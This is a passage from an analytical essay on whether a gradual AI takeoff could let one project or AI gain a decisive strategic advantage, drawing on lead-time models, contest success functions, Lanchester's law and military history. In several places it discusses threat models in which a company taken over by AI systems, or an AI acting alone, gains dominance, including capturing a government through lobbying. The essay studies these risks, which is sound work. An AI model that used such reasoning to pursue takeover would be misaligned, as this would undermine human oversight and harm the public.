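If each rival's speedup depends on its own past progress, the leader speeds up three years before the follower. Its lead stays at three years, but the ratio of their capabilities rises from 1.23 to 8 over that period. If the speedup depends on shared progress instead, both speed up at the same time. The ratio stays at 1.23, and the follower then needs less than four months to cover the same difference in capability.

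Real projects would fall somewhere in between. If a project's own work and public progress multiply each other's effects, the leader's time lead equals its head start in its own work times the share of growth that comes from that work. A three-year head start then gives a lead of 0.3 years if the project's own work supplies 10% of growth, and 0.9 years if it supplies 30%. If public ideas add to each side's stock instead, the leader does worse. In the example with 1,000 public ideas, adding another 1,000 cuts the leader's ratio from 1.09 to 1.04.

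A reader of the review asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and said there was probably a better model along those lines. A shorter time lead is not always a weaker one. If a leader is already eight times as capable as its rivals, a shared tenfold speed-up cuts its lead from 30 years to 3 but leaves it eight times as capable. This is a problem for Kokotajlo's original argument, because a three-year lead at today's pace is usually a small lead in capability, and a shared speed-up leaves it small.

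### Can the follower copy at the new pace?

The row of the table that applies depends largely on whether discoveries reach the follower as fast as the leader makes them. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, knowledge spreads between AI laboratories when researchers gossip, change employers, or reconstruct other laboratories' innovations from public information. Visible results may also encourage rivals by showing that a breakthrough is possible, even if the methods stay secret.

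Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson discussed Davidson's analysis for Forethought in August 2025. Kokotajlo argued that if one country were advancing at 100 times the normal pace, foreign engineers would still need about as long as they do now to take apart a new product and learn how to make it, so the product would be obsolete by the time they could copy it. Davidson replied that copying should speed up at least as much as inventing, because the foreign engineers would have AI too and would start with more clues than the inventors had.

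Kokotajlo had in mind a world where only the leader has superintelligent AI, while Davidson assumed that other countries could use AI nearly as good. Davidson then agreed that copying might plausibly be too slow if the leader had a six-month lead in a very fast software explosion. He added that once software progress levelled off, followers would get AI about as good as the leader's, and they might still catch up if building up factories and robots took many more years. Slow copying preserves the leader's head start, but copying has to stay slow until the leader has turned its advantage into something that lasts.

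### Where the leader starts

A project can also be far ahead of the next-best project and still have only a small share of the world's resources. Kokotajlo took his 30-year figure from the most powerful states, which were already large. The reader who raised the question of starting size objected that he then applied it to far smaller projects, such as the billion-dollar one that needs about seventeen doublings. Three doublings would leave that project with about 1/12,500 of the world's resources. If we start when a project is three doublings from dominance, we leave most of its growth unexplained.

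Kokotajlo replied that he had been thinking of a large country growing fast through AI, and that this would still count as dominance through a gradual takeoff. But he also thought a company or an AI acting on its own could achieve dominance this way. He argued that income is a poor measure of how close someone is to taking over, since Cortés had a tiny fraction of Mexico's income and population when he landed. The reader answered that money buys more of what matters now than it did then, and that AI companies don't obviously have a larger share of military power than of spending.

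Kokotajlo conceded that how long a lead a group needs should vary with its size. He guessed that the Estonia of 2020 could probably have conquered the world of 1920, but he was less sure about the world of 1970. The concession matters because he got his range of 0.3 to 3 years by dividing a figure for great powers, and a small project would have to start from a larger figure.

Another reader noted that a company 30 years ahead is not the same as a country 30 years ahead. A modern aircraft maker sent back 30 years might build very little, because it would lack the materials and components that other firms supply. AI has more uses than aircraft, but an AI company with much better software would still depend on other firms' chips and machines.

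In his review, Kokotajlo suggests that a company could avoid most of the seventeen doublings by gaining control of something larger. He imagines a corporation, probably one that AI systems have already taken over, gaining control of the United States government through technology-enhanced lobbying and activism rather than by fighting it. This would make up for the company's small starting size, but it depends on political influence, which a lead in research doesn't automatically provide.

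### What survives

Kokotajlo still holds that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough in such a takeoff and that leads of this length are fairly common, but he has dropped his argument that the leader could probably keep such a lead. In the discussion under *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he says the corrected argument supports nearly the opposite conclusion, because time leads tend to shrink more strongly the more widely progress is distributed.

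Some forces counteract the automatic shrinking of a lead. A leading project attracts talent and investment, collects more data as more people use its products, and may lobby for rules that slow its competitors. Kokotajlo thinks these forces would have to be very strong to offset the shrinking. He also thinks it would probably be enough for a decisive advantage if one corporation did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He gives no calculation for the 30%, so it is best read as a guess about how concentrated progress would have to be.

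The formulas still hold after the correction. Under them, smooth progress can leave rivals far apart, since a follower on the same curve can be 8 or 11 times less capable than the leader. A gradual rise can produce an overwhelming gap if the leader's own work drives a large part of its progress, if others copy slowly, or if the leader was far ahead in capability to begin with. Sotala observes that ordinary economic growth has often given one attacker a temporary advantage, as we would expect if those conditions held for a while and then lapsed.

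Kokotajlo admits that his corrected model seems to conflict with his reading of history, in which rapid takeovers have happened many times and power has become steadily more concentrated. This may be partly because the model includes only discovery and copying. A conqueror also takes the loser's land, labour and wealth, so a temporary lead in capability can become a permanent difference in size.

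## How much superiority does it take to win?

The formulas for leads don't show whether a leader eight or eleven times as capable as its rival would win a war. That depends on how strongly the outcome responds to a difference in capability. If the response is strong, a gradual rise in capability can change the winner quite suddenly.

### From a capability ratio to a chance of winning

A contest success function is a formula that turns two sides' resources into each side's chance of winning. A common version depends only on the capability ratio, R:

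p = R^m / (1 + R^m)

Here p is the chance that the first side wins, R is its capability divided by its opponent's, and m measures how decisive superiority is. The first side's odds of winning are R^m to 1, so equal sides always have an even chance, and a side that is twice as capable has odds of 2 to 1 if m is 1 and 8 to 1 if m is 3. The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the formula for contests over government favours. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, extended the idea to battles, elections, lawsuits and rivalry between siblings.

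A 90% chance of winning, or odds of 9 to 1, requires ninefold superiority if m is 1 but only about 2.1-fold superiority if m is 3. The last column of the table below describes a side that starts well behind but doubles its capability relative to its rival's every ten years.

| m | Ratio for a 90% chance | Ratio for a 99% chance | Time to go from a 10% to a 90% chance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9 | 99 | 63 years |
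| 3 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 21 years |
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 6 years |

Relative capability rises at the same steady pace in every row. If m is 1, the balance shifts over a lifetime. If m is 10, the same growth turns a probable loser into a probable winner in about six years, and someone who knew only the results of the wars might well conclude that the technology had improved suddenly.

A high m also makes short leads more valuable. In the earlier example, the capability ratio between two rivals rises from 1.23 to 8. This raises the leader's chance of winning from 55% to 89% if m is 1, and from 65% to 99.8% if m is 3.

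*Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls a contest "rich-rewarding" if m is above 1 and "poor-rewarding" if it is below 1. In a poor-rewarding contest, the weaker side has a good chance of winning even with far fewer resources. If m is 0.5, for example, the stronger side needs 81 times its opponent's resources to have a 90% chance of winning.

Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, estimated m at about 0.7 for 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe and about 3.4 for 188 engagements in the Second World War. At those values, a 90% chance of winning requires a ratio of 23 in the first case and 1.9 in the second.

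The two estimates use different measures of strength, so the gap between them doesn't show that modern war is much more decisive. The seventeenth-century figures are headcounts, while the later data give ratios of combat power, which allow for more than numbers. Headcounts leave out differences in training, guns and position, which probably pushes the estimate of m down. Generals also choose their battles, so a commander who chose to fight with far fewer men may often have had some other advantage that the data leave out.

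The chance of winning may depend on the difference between the two sides' forces rather than their ratio, as in a second formula that Hirshleifer proposed. Under this formula, if both sides double their forces, the ratio stays the same but the difference doubles, so the stronger side becomes more likely to win. A leader with a constant time lead and a constant capability ratio would therefore become harder to beat as both sides grew. Hwang found that the ratio formula fitted the seventeenth-century battles somewhat better, though he calls this conclusion tentative.

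### Rating states like chess players

Kokotajlo stated his 2019 claims about great powers on the Elo scale, which rates chess players by their results against one another. If we ignore draws, a player rated 400 points above an opponent has 10 to 1 odds of winning, or a chance of about 91%. Another 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The scale is therefore a contest success function in different units. A 400-point advantage corresponds to a capability ratio of 10 if m is 1 and about 2.2 if m is 3.

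He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than Poland, and also about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. He put the Axis powers of 1941 about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which would have given them a 15% chance of winning.

A chess rating is based on many games, but each of these wars was fought at most once. An Elo rating is also a single number meant to measure a player's strength against any opponent. An army's strength depends much more than a chess player's on where it fights, how far it is from its supplies and what the opponent has prepared for.

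World domination would also take better odds than a single victory. A state that fights ten wars with a 91% chance of winning each will win all ten only about 39% of the time, if the results are independent. For a 90% chance of winning all ten, it needs odds of about 94 to 1 in each. That takes 94-fold superiority if m is 1, but only about 4.6-fold if m is 3, so the extra margin may be modest where superiority is very decisive.

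### Numbers against quality

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a model in 1916 of how numbers and quality trade off in battle. Suppose x soldiers face y soldiers and everyone can fire at everyone on the other side. Hwang gives the two sides' losses as

dx/dt = −κy and dy/dt = −φx

where φ is the rate at which each soldier on the first side disables enemies, and κ is the same rate for the second side. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that φx² − κy² stays constant throughout the battle. The side with the larger product of quality and squared numbers therefore wins, which is why this is known as the square law. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

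Under the square law, it is very hard for quality to compensate for small numbers. A force outnumbered ten to one needs a hundredfold superiority per soldier to be evenly matched. A country with 5% of the world's soldiers that fought all the others at once would be outnumbered 19 to 1 and would need a 361-fold superiority.

A hundredfold superiority may be less extreme than it sounds, because a soldier who disables enemies ten times as fast and is ten times as hard to hit has it. A coalition also loses most of the benefit of its numbers if its armies fight separately. A force needs to be a hundred times as good per soldier to beat ten armies of its own size together, but only ten times as good to beat them one after another, because each victory uses up the same amount of its strength.

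Lanchester's model leaves no room for luck. Hirshleifer treats it as the limit of the contest success function as m goes to infinity, so that a side slightly below parity always loses and a side slightly above it always wins. But the winner's losses fall more gradually as its advantage grows. If the winner's strength (quality times the square of numbers) is only 10% greater than the loser's, it loses 70% of its own force in a fight to the finish. With four times the loser's strength, it loses 13%, and with a hundred times, 0.5%. A state that hopes to dominate many rivals needs to win with few losses, so it may be able to beat one opponent well before it can beat them all.

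The square law fails when soldiers can't concentrate their fire. If a guerrilla force hides, its opponents have to fire blindly into an area, so they hit fewer people when fewer are there. Fighting strength is then proportional to numbers rather than to their square, and a tenfold superiority per soldier is enough to offset being outnumbered ten to one. The same is roughly true in a narrow pass where only a few people can fight at a time. The basic equations also leave out retreat, surrender and reinforcements. Hwang cites two analyses that confirmed Lanchester's model with data from Iwo Jima in 1945, but that battle suits the model unusually well because the island's defenders could neither withdraw nor bring in more troops.

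### The Gulf War

In early 1991 a US-led coalition took about six weeks to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Of roughly 795,000 coalition troops, about 240 died in combat, or fewer than one in 3,000. Estimates of Iraqi military deaths are very uncertain but often range from 20,000 to 50,000.

Under Lanchester's law, a side can win with losses as low as one soldier in 3,000 only if it is about 1,500 times as strong as its opponent. Even if the coalition had outnumbered the Iraqis two to one, each coalition soldier would have had to be nearly 400 times as effective as an Iraqi soldier. Coalition losses were this low partly because many Iraqis surrendered or fled instead of fighting to the finish, but better tanks alone still don't explain the rest.

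Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that coalition technology produced such one-sided results in the 1991 Gulf War only in combination with a large gap in skill. Iraqi units piled sand in front of their vehicles, which marked their positions without stopping modern shells, and they often failed to post lookouts to warn of an attack. American crews with thermal sights and accurate guns could exploit these mistakes at long range.

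Biddle pointed out that US Marines with older tanks also took very few losses, so the newest equipment alone probably doesn't explain the result. Skill alone doesn't explain it either, since earlier armies with a large advantage in skill had suffered much heavier losses. Computer simulations of the tank battle at 73 Easting supported his argument, because American losses rose sharply when analysts either corrected the Iraqis' mistakes or removed some of the Americans' advanced equipment.

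If technology and skill multiply each other's effects, a steady improvement in weapons could have little visible effect against a competent enemy but an overwhelming effect against an incompetent one. Historians would then struggle to infer a single value of m from the results. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American research centre, takes a similar view of military revolutions. It quotes the Pentagon strategist Andrew Marshall, who held that technology makes a revolution possible but that armies must also develop new ways of operating and often new organisations.

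In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War as an analogy for AI. He attributes the coalition's victory to a 20- to 30-year lead in military technology, including guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. By his count, the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI would compress decades of progress into that time.

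The war shows how much damage a technological lead can do without any single miraculous weapon. But if Biddle is right, Iraqi mistakes caused part of the effect that Aschenbrenner attributes to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and a competent opponent with equally old equipment would have done better. Aschenbrenner could answer that superintelligent AI would provide skill as well as weapons, since it could plan campaigns and train crews. That would strengthen his analogy, provided the other side's AI was much worse at those tasks too.

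Iraq was also a much weaker opponent than a rival great power would be. It had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it faced a coalition that included several of the world's largest economies. Even so, the coalition stopped after freeing Kuwait and left Saddam Hussein in power, so the war did not test whether the coalition could have controlled Iraq.

### When an advantage becomes overmatch

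*Winning Without Technological Advantage* (Tollast and Watling 2026), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, argues that the benefit of better technology rises non-linearly with the size of the gap. It uses "overmatch" to mean a gap so large that one side should consistently win a direct engagement. An American F-16V fighter is better than a Russian Su-35S, but a Su-35S with a good pilot and good tactics could still threaten it. The Su-35S would struggle to detect an F-22, however, and would probably lose to it even with the better pilot. This resembles a contest with a high m, in which skill can reverse a small advantage but not a large one.

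Superiority in one kind of combat doesn't always carry over to another. In the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian fighter jets could jam, outrange and track Ukrainian ones, and would have won a war between the two air forces alone. But Ukraine's ground-based missile systems, although inferior to Russia's, could track and hit Russian aircraft. Once their command network recovered from the initial attack, they closed Ukrainian airspace to those aircraft.

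The relevant comparison is therefore between whole systems of weapons. Tollast and Watling note that many French tanks in 1940 were as good as German ones or better, but German radios let tanks, infantry and aircraft act together faster than the French could respond. When Libya fought Chad in the 1980s, it had bombers, attack helicopters, heavy artillery and armour, while Chad at first had nothing comparable. Chad later obtained portable missiles and American satellite intelligence, and its fast-moving forces badly defeated Libya several times in 1987.

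An advantage can also fade while the technology stays the same. Western air power was decisive against Iraq in 1991, but similar air campaigns in the Balkans later in the decade were far less effective. According to Tollast and Watling, the Serbs had no important technology that Iraq had lacked. They were better trained and had seen what Western aircraft could do, so they relied on simple but competent countermeasures. If a leader reveals an advantage without ending the contest, its other rivals have time to study it.

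They describe how a weaker side can win by accepting heavy losses, attacking whatever the enemy's advantage depends on, fighting where the enemy's best weapons work badly, or striking first. Most of these tactics become much harder if the enemy can see what the weaker side is doing, so they recommend staying competitive in surveillance above all. Superiority in surveillance could therefore be worth more than an equally large lead in firepower.

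These cases don't show how often weaker sides win. Tollast and Watling were looking for ways British forces could succeed with worse equipment, so they had good reason to discuss successes. They warn that their sample is small and their conclusions aren't definitive. They also observe that severely overmatched defenders usually lost modern urban battles, such as Mosul and the second battle of Fallujah, even though cities are good places to hide.

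### Afghanistan after 2001

The United States invaded Afghanistan in October 2001 and, with Afghan allies, drove the Taliban from power in about two months. A reader of Kokotajlo's 2019 essay noted that most serious weapons in the country dated from the Soviet war of the 1980s. The invasion came fairly close to the contest Kokotajlo had imagined, between armies 30 years apart in technology. But the Taliban recovered, fought for two decades, and retook Kabul in August 2021 as American forces withdrew. Kokotajlo accepted the example but wasn't sure what it implied for AI.

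For most of the war, the technical gap gave the United States roughly the advantage we would expect in direct combat. American aircraft could strike almost anywhere, while the Taliban had no air force and usually avoided large battles. But the United States wanted a friendly Afghan government that could survive on its own. Being likely to win each battle didn't achieve that, because the Taliban could retreat into the countryside or across the border into Pakistan and wait.

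Hirshleifer thought his formula based on the difference in forces suited such conditions, where the weaker side has refuges, information is poor and the winner grows tired or distracted. In one of his examples, a side that commits no forces still keeps almost 7% of the prize, because the winner cannot find and take everything. Ewerhart (2021) shows in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* that the outcome in this kind of model can be peace, submission, insurgency or war. None of these models includes a government's patience with a costly occupation, which probably mattered as much in Afghanistan as the balance of forces.

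Whether Afghanistan counts against a decisive strategic advantage depends on what domination requires. The United States could have destroyed far more of the country than it did, and it held back partly for political and moral reasons. A leader that only wanted to stop a rival from building a certain weapon might need repeated strikes and good intelligence, but not a friendly government. A leader that wanted to rule would face the same problem the United States did, unless its technology also made occupation much easier.

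The technical gap can also shrink during a long war. Tollast and Watling note that Afghan fighters began the war against the Soviet Union with old British rifles and ended it with guided anti-aircraft and anti-tank missiles. The missiles came from abroad, so the Soviet Union's advantage depended partly on whether other powers helped its enemy.

### Cortés and Pizarro

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532 with 168. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo develops his earlier point that a takeover doesn't require great wealth. He thinks the conquerors had better technology than the people they conquered, but not overwhelmingly better, and he attributes much of their success to experience and skilful diplomacy. By analogy, an AI might not need to be vastly superhuman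 to take over.

Historians such as Matthew Restall put much more weight on local allies. The Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs joined Cortés, and in the final siege of the Aztec capital in 1521, fewer than a thousand Spaniards fought beside tens of thousands of local soldiers. Smallpox had already spread through the city and killed the emperor Cuitláhuac. In Peru, Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war over the Inca throne. After readers pressed him about disease, Kokotajlo accepted that he might need to limit his lesson about such takeovers to times of chaos.

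The square law also makes it implausible that technology alone explains the Spanish victory. If 500 Spaniards had fought 50,000 equally determined opponents on open ground, each Spaniard would have needed to be 10,000 times as effective as each opponent. With 50,000 allies, the two sides would have been roughly equal in number, and the Spaniards' horses, steel weapons and guns could have given them the advantage.

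But allies don't explain why Spain ended up ruling Mexico instead of the Tlaxcalans, who supplied far more soldiers. Spain could keep sending people and equipment across the Atlantic, while repeated epidemics weakened its allies and enemies alike. Cortés also held together a coalition whose members had little reason to trust one another, which fits Kokotajlo's emphasis on diplomacy.

Kokotajlo's third case, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, helps separate the effects of technology from those of disease. Albuquerque seized several important ports around the Indian Ocean in the early sixteenth century, in a region where European diseases gave him no comparable advantage. Portugal gained great influence over maritime trade but didn't conquer the large empires inland.

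European ships, steel and firearms had improved over centuries, so none of these conquests depended on a recent jump in technology. But the Aztecs and Incas encountered these improvements all at once. Rivals who can watch each other's progress have more time to copy it or form a coalition before they fight.

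## Was the military rifle a sudden jump, and what did it decide?

In 1800 a European foot soldier stood upright to load his musket, fired about three shots a minute and rarely hit anyone more than 75 metres away. His counterpart in 1900 could fire more than ten shots a minute while lying down and hit targets several hundred metres away, and a machine gun could fire ten shots a second. People who think gradual progress can produce dominance often cite this change, because European armies conquered most of Africa and much of Asia during it. The example supports them only if the rifle improved gradually and better weapons contributed much to the conquests.

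### From the musket to the Maxim gun

The standard infantry weapon of the eighteenth century was the smoothbore flintlock musket, such as the British Brown Bess. A soldier poured powder down the barrel from the front, then rammed in a loose-fitting lead ball. The loose fit made loading quick, but the ball flew off at a slightly unpredictable angle. Armies therefore lined their soldiers up shoulder to shoulder and had them fire together, since some of the many inaccurate shots would hit a dense enemy formation.

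Gunsmiths had known since about 1500 that spiral grooves inside the barrel, called rifling, make a bullet spin and fly straighter. But the ball had to grip the grooves, so soldiers had to force it down the barrel, which was slow. For three centuries most armies gave rifles only to small units of marksmen. In 1849 the French officer Claude-Étienne Minié designed a conical bullet slightly narrower than the barrel. It slid down easily, and its hollow base expanded into the grooves when the powder exploded. Ordinary infantry could now load about as fast as before and hit targets several times as far away, though they still usually stood to load.

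A breech-loading rifle loads from the rear of the barrel, so a soldier can reload while lying down or crouching behind cover. In 1841 Prussia adopted the first one to see wide military use, Johann Nicolaus von Dreyse's needle gun. It fired about six rounds a minute, but hot gas leaked from the breech and its range was fairly short. Metal cartridges stopped the leak in the 1860s, and rifles such as the Russian Berdan and the British Martini-Henry then combined fast loading with long range.

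Repeating rifles, which hold several cartridges in a magazine, became standard in the 1880s and 1890s. Smokeless powder arrived at about the same time, so firing no longer covered a line of soldiers in white smoke that blocked their view and gave away their position. The Gatling gun of 1862 needed someone to turn a crank, but in 1884 Hiram Maxim built a machine gun that used the recoil of each shot to load and fire the next. It could fire about 600 rounds a minute.

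*Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), by the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization (HERO), a group of American military historians, gives rough figures for each step. Its lethality index multiplies the number of shots a weapon can fire per hour by factors for range, accuracy, reliability, the number of people each shot can hit and the chance that a hit disables someone.

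| Weapon | Effective range (yards) | Shots per hour | Lethality index |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 18th-century flintlock musket | 100 | 110 | 47 |
| Early 19th-century rifle | 300 | 40 | 36 |
| Mid-19th-century rifle with conical bullet | 600 | 150 | 154 |
| Late 19th-century breech-loading rifle | 500 | 300 | 229 |
| Magazine rifle of 1903 | 800 | 600 | 778 |
| First World War machine gun | 600 | 16,000 | 12,700 |

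By this measure, the early rifle was slightly worse than the musket, despite having three times the range. Each later rifle scored 1.5 to 4.3 times as high as the weapon before it. The machine gun scored 16 times as high as the magazine rifle.

### An 800-year curve

In *Discovering a Regularity*, Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019) of the US Army Research Laboratory looked for a smooth trend over a much longer period. They collected data on more than 120 infantry weapons since about 1200, from longbows and crossbows to assault rifles, mostly from western Europe and the United States. For each weapon they recorded muzzle velocity (V), maximum effective range (D), projectile mass (M) and maximum rate of fire (R).

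None of these attributes followed an obvious trend by itself, and neither did the energy of the projectile as it left the weapon. So Kott and colleagues combined all four into an index that they call a "figure of regularity":

index = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ × V^2.0 × D^2.35 × M^0.61 × R^0.39

Velocity is in metres per second, range in metres, mass in kilograms and rate of fire in rounds per minute. They fixed the power of V at 2 so that the index would contain the projectile's energy. They then chose the other powers and the shape of a growth curve together to make the index follow the curve as closely as possible.

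They tried five curves. The simplest is exponential, with the index growing by the same percentage every year. In the next three, the percentage rises over time. The last follows one exponential until 1832 and a faster one afterwards, because the 1820s to the 1840s produced the percussion cap (a more reliable way to ignite the powder), the needle gun and the Minié bullet.

| Growth curve | R² | BIC | Forecast error |
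|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exponential | 0.942 | −303 | 13.3% |
| Quadratic exponential | 0.955 | −326 | 11.2% |
| Cubic exponential | 0.950 | −315 | 17.9% |
| Double exponential | 0.955 | −318 | 11.4% |
| Two exponentials, break in 1832 | 0.961 | −334 | 15.3% |

R² is the share of the variation the curve accounts for. BIC is a score that penalises extra parameters, and lower is better. The forecast error is how far off each curve was in predicting later weapons after being fitted to those available by 1800 or 1900.

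They preferred the quadratic exponential, which is simple and had the smallest forecast error:

log₁₀(index) = 1 + 8.27 × 10⁻⁶ × (year − 1200)²

The index grew superexponentially. On the fitted curve, its doubling time fell from about 180 years in 1300 to 35 years in 1722 and 27 years in 1870.

Their values for two weapons show how the index works:

| | Brown Bess musket (1722) | Berdan rifle (1870) |
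|---|---:|---:|
| Muzzle velocity (m/s) | 457 | 437 |
| Maximum effective range (m) | 75 | 270 |
| Projectile mass (kg) | 0.0321 | 0.0198 |
| Rate of fire (rounds per minute) | 3 | 7 |

The index rises about 19-fold from the Brown Bess to the Berdan, while the fitted curve rises 29-fold over the same 148 years. The Berdan's longer range alone multiplies the index by 20, and its faster fire roughly makes up for its lighter and slightly slower bullet. The curve had reached the Berdan's 1870 level by about 1834, so by this measure the rifle was about 36 years behind the trend.

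If this curve is roughly right, a short lead in small arms gave a country little advantage in the nineteenth century. With a doubling time of 27 years, a country ten years ahead of a rival would have had weapons only about 1.3 times as good. An army with a rifle like the Berdan would have had a much larger advantage over opponents who still used muskets like the Brown Bess.

AI Impacts came to a similar but more tentative conclusion in *Effects of breech loading rifles on historic trends in firearm progress* (2020). The best candidate it found for a jump in rate of fire was the British Ferguson rifle, first used in 1777, which fired about six rounds a minute when well-trained British soldiers could already fire about four with a musket. The Ferguson was expensive and fragile, so few soldiers had one. Some revolvers were even older, and nineteenth-century ones fired at least as fast as breech-loaders.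 AI Impacts concluded that breech-loading rifles probably weren't a discontinuity in rate of fire, but did not know whether they were one in military strength. It had not looked into the subject in depth, though nothing it read suggested such a jump.

### Smooth by which measure?

The main objection to the 800-year curve is that Kott and colleagues built the index to be smooth. Almost any technology improves smoothly on some measure, and a researcher who can combine several attributes has many measures to choose from. If one smooth measure were enough to show that progress was gradual, almost no invention would count as a jump.

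Kott and colleagues leave the question of whether their index measures performance to future research, and they warn that raising a weapon's score doesn't necessarily make it a better weapon. Their weights also depend heavily on the growth curve they assume. The exponent on rate of fire is 0.02 with exponential growth and 0.92 with cubic growth. They reject the first value as implausible because armies have always cared a lot about firing faster.

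The fit could still reveal some jumps. None of the weights can be negative, so a weapon that was suddenly far better in all four respects would stand out whatever the weights. Several large jumps in a single important attribute would probably also have been hard to mask, because the fit has only a few parameters for more than 120 weapons.

The fit could easily hide smaller discontinuities, because the index covers such an enormous range that a weapon can be well off the curve without much effect on R². For example, the curve's value for 1870 is 2.4 times the Berdan's. A rifle twice as good as the curve predicted for that year would have been about 25 years early, which would make it a "moderate" discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. The forecast errors are also larger than they seem, because they appear to be errors in the logarithm of the index. An error of 11% in a logarithm of 4.3, roughly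 the Berdan's, is a factor of about three in the index itself.

The curve with a break in 1832 has the best R² and BIC of the five. It did worse on forecasts, but a forecaster in 1800 had no way to know about a break that came 32 years later. The data therefore don't show whether small arms improved along one accelerating curve or changed pace in the 1830s.

There are also problems with the data. In *Data Used for the ARL Paper*, the historian Christopher Lawrence (2019) points out an odd entry in the larger collection of 195 weapons from which the small arms come. It lists a seventeenth-century horseman with a muzzle-loading gun at 30 shots per minute, while no other muzzle-loader exceeds three. Kott had averaged the gun with a sword and counted sword strokes as shots. The horseman isn't an infantry weapon and shouldn't affect the curve, but the entry shows how much judgement goes into such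 data. Lawrence also notes that Kott uses each weapon's maximum rate of fire, not a rate that a soldier could keep up. The modern M27 rifle counts as firing 700 rounds a minute, which would empty a 30-round magazine in under three seconds.

Better evidence would come from a measure fixed without looking at the weapons' dates. Armies often tested guns by having soldiers fire at a large target from several distances and counting the hits, and a long series of comparable trials would show directly whether any new weapon was far ahead of its time. Forecasts are another independent test, because nobody can adjust the weights in advance to fit future weapons. *Anticipating the Next Technology* (Kott, Perconti and Leslie, 2021) uses the same curve to predict that the best small arms of 2050 will score about six times as high as the best in its data.

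HERO's index is nearly independent, because its designers weren't looking for a smooth trend, though HERO admits that it chose some of the numbers "somewhat arbitrarily and intuitively". Both indices show rifles improving in several steps, but they give weight to different improvements. A sixfold increase in range multiplies a weapon's score by 67 on Kott's index but by at most about two on HERO's, which depends much more on the rate of fire. HERO's index rises only fivefold from the flintlock to the breech-loader.

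The largest step among these guns is from the breech-loading rifle to the machine gun, which scores 55 times as high on HERO's index. The index rises about 2.5-fold from the seventeenth-century musket to the eighteenth-century flintlock, or very roughly 2.5-fold per century. At that pace, a 55-fold rise would have taken more than four centuries. HERO has no entry for the Gatling gun, which would split the rise into smaller steps, and a machine gun needs a crew of several people. Even so, the machine gun looks much more like a jump than the rifle does. Kott's curve doesn't include it, because the data cover only weapons that one soldier can operate alone.

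Losses in battle are an imperfect measure of a weapon's power because they also depend on how the other side adapts. The Dupuy Institute's *What Is The Relationship Between Rate of Fire and Military Effectiveness?* (2016) reports that average casualty rates in land combat have fallen since the seventeenth century, apart from a rise in the early and middle nineteenth, even though weapons became far more lethal. Armies adapted by spreading out, moving faster and letting junior officers make more decisions. By the late twentieth century, 100,000 soldiers occupied about 4,000 times as much ground as in antiquity. Rifles did change which weapons caused the most losses. Before 1850, artillery caused more casualties than small arms, but in the wars of the following decades, infantry with rifles caused most of them.

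### Prussia against Austria

On 3 July 1866, 25 years after Prussia adopted the needle gun, about 221,000 Prussians fought some 206,000 to 215,000 Austrians and Saxons near Königgrätz in Bohemia. Prussia lost about 9,200 soldiers killed, wounded or missing. Its opponents lost between 32,000 and 45,000, or 3.5 to 5 times as many. About half of the opponents' losses were prisoners, so the difference in killed and wounded was smaller. At Náchod a week earlier, the Prussians had lost about 1,100 soldiers and the Austrians about 5,700.

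The needle gun probably contributed much to Prussia's victory. Prussian soldiers could fire it lying down, and several times as fast as the Austrians could fire their muzzle-loading rifles. The Austrians had a longer-range rifle and better artillery, but they made the needle gun more effective than it had to be by attacking in dense columns with bayonets. A second Prussian army also arrived on their flank in the early afternoon, turning a hard battle into a rout.

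The losing side's rifle might well score higher on Kott's index than the needle gun. Other things being equal, a rifle with twice the range of another and a third of its rate of fire scores more than three times as high. But at Königgrätz, firing faster from cover seems to have mattered more than range. If the less effective rifle can score higher, smooth growth in the index is weak evidence that military advantage also grew smoothly.

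The gap between the two rifles did not come from a sudden breakthrough, or even from a well-kept secret. Austrian soldiers had fought Denmark in 1864 alongside Prussians armed with needle guns. Austria's commanders knew about the weapon but feared that soldiers firing so fast would waste ammunition. In HERO's study, the historian Theodore Ropp describes military innovation as discontinuous partly because wars alternate with long periods of peace. Improvements accumulate for decades while nobody can be sure how much they matter, and their effects then appear all at once in the next war.

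Prussia's lead in rifles ended the same year, when France adopted the Chassepot, a breech-loader with about twice the range of the needle gun. When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, the French had the better rifle. At Gravelotte, the largest battle of that war, about 188,000 Germans attacked 113,000 French. The Germans lost roughly 20,000 soldiers and the French roughly 12,000. Prussia and its allies still won the battle and the war, helped by better artillery, larger numbers and faster mobilisation.

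The political results of 1866 lasted much longer. Prussia annexed several German states, took control of the armies of others and excluded Austria from German affairs. It had used a brief advantage in weapons to gain people and territory, which helped it in 1870. It did not dominate Europe, though, and Austria remained a great power.

HERO found that weapons have been "remarkably similar" among the major military powers. That makes Königgrätz an unusual case, and even there the better rifle was only one of several Prussian advantages.

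### Isandlwana, Adwa and Omdurman

The gaps were usually larger in colonial wars, but the results still varied. The figures for African losses in the table are rough.

| Battle | European-led force | Opposing force | European-led dead | Opposing dead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Isandlwana, 1879 | 1,800 | 20,000 | 1,300 | 1,000–3,000 |
| Adwa, 1896 | 17,700 | about 100,000 | 6,000–7,000 | 4,000–5,000 |
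| Omdurman, 1898 | 26,000 | 52,000 | 48 | 11,000 |
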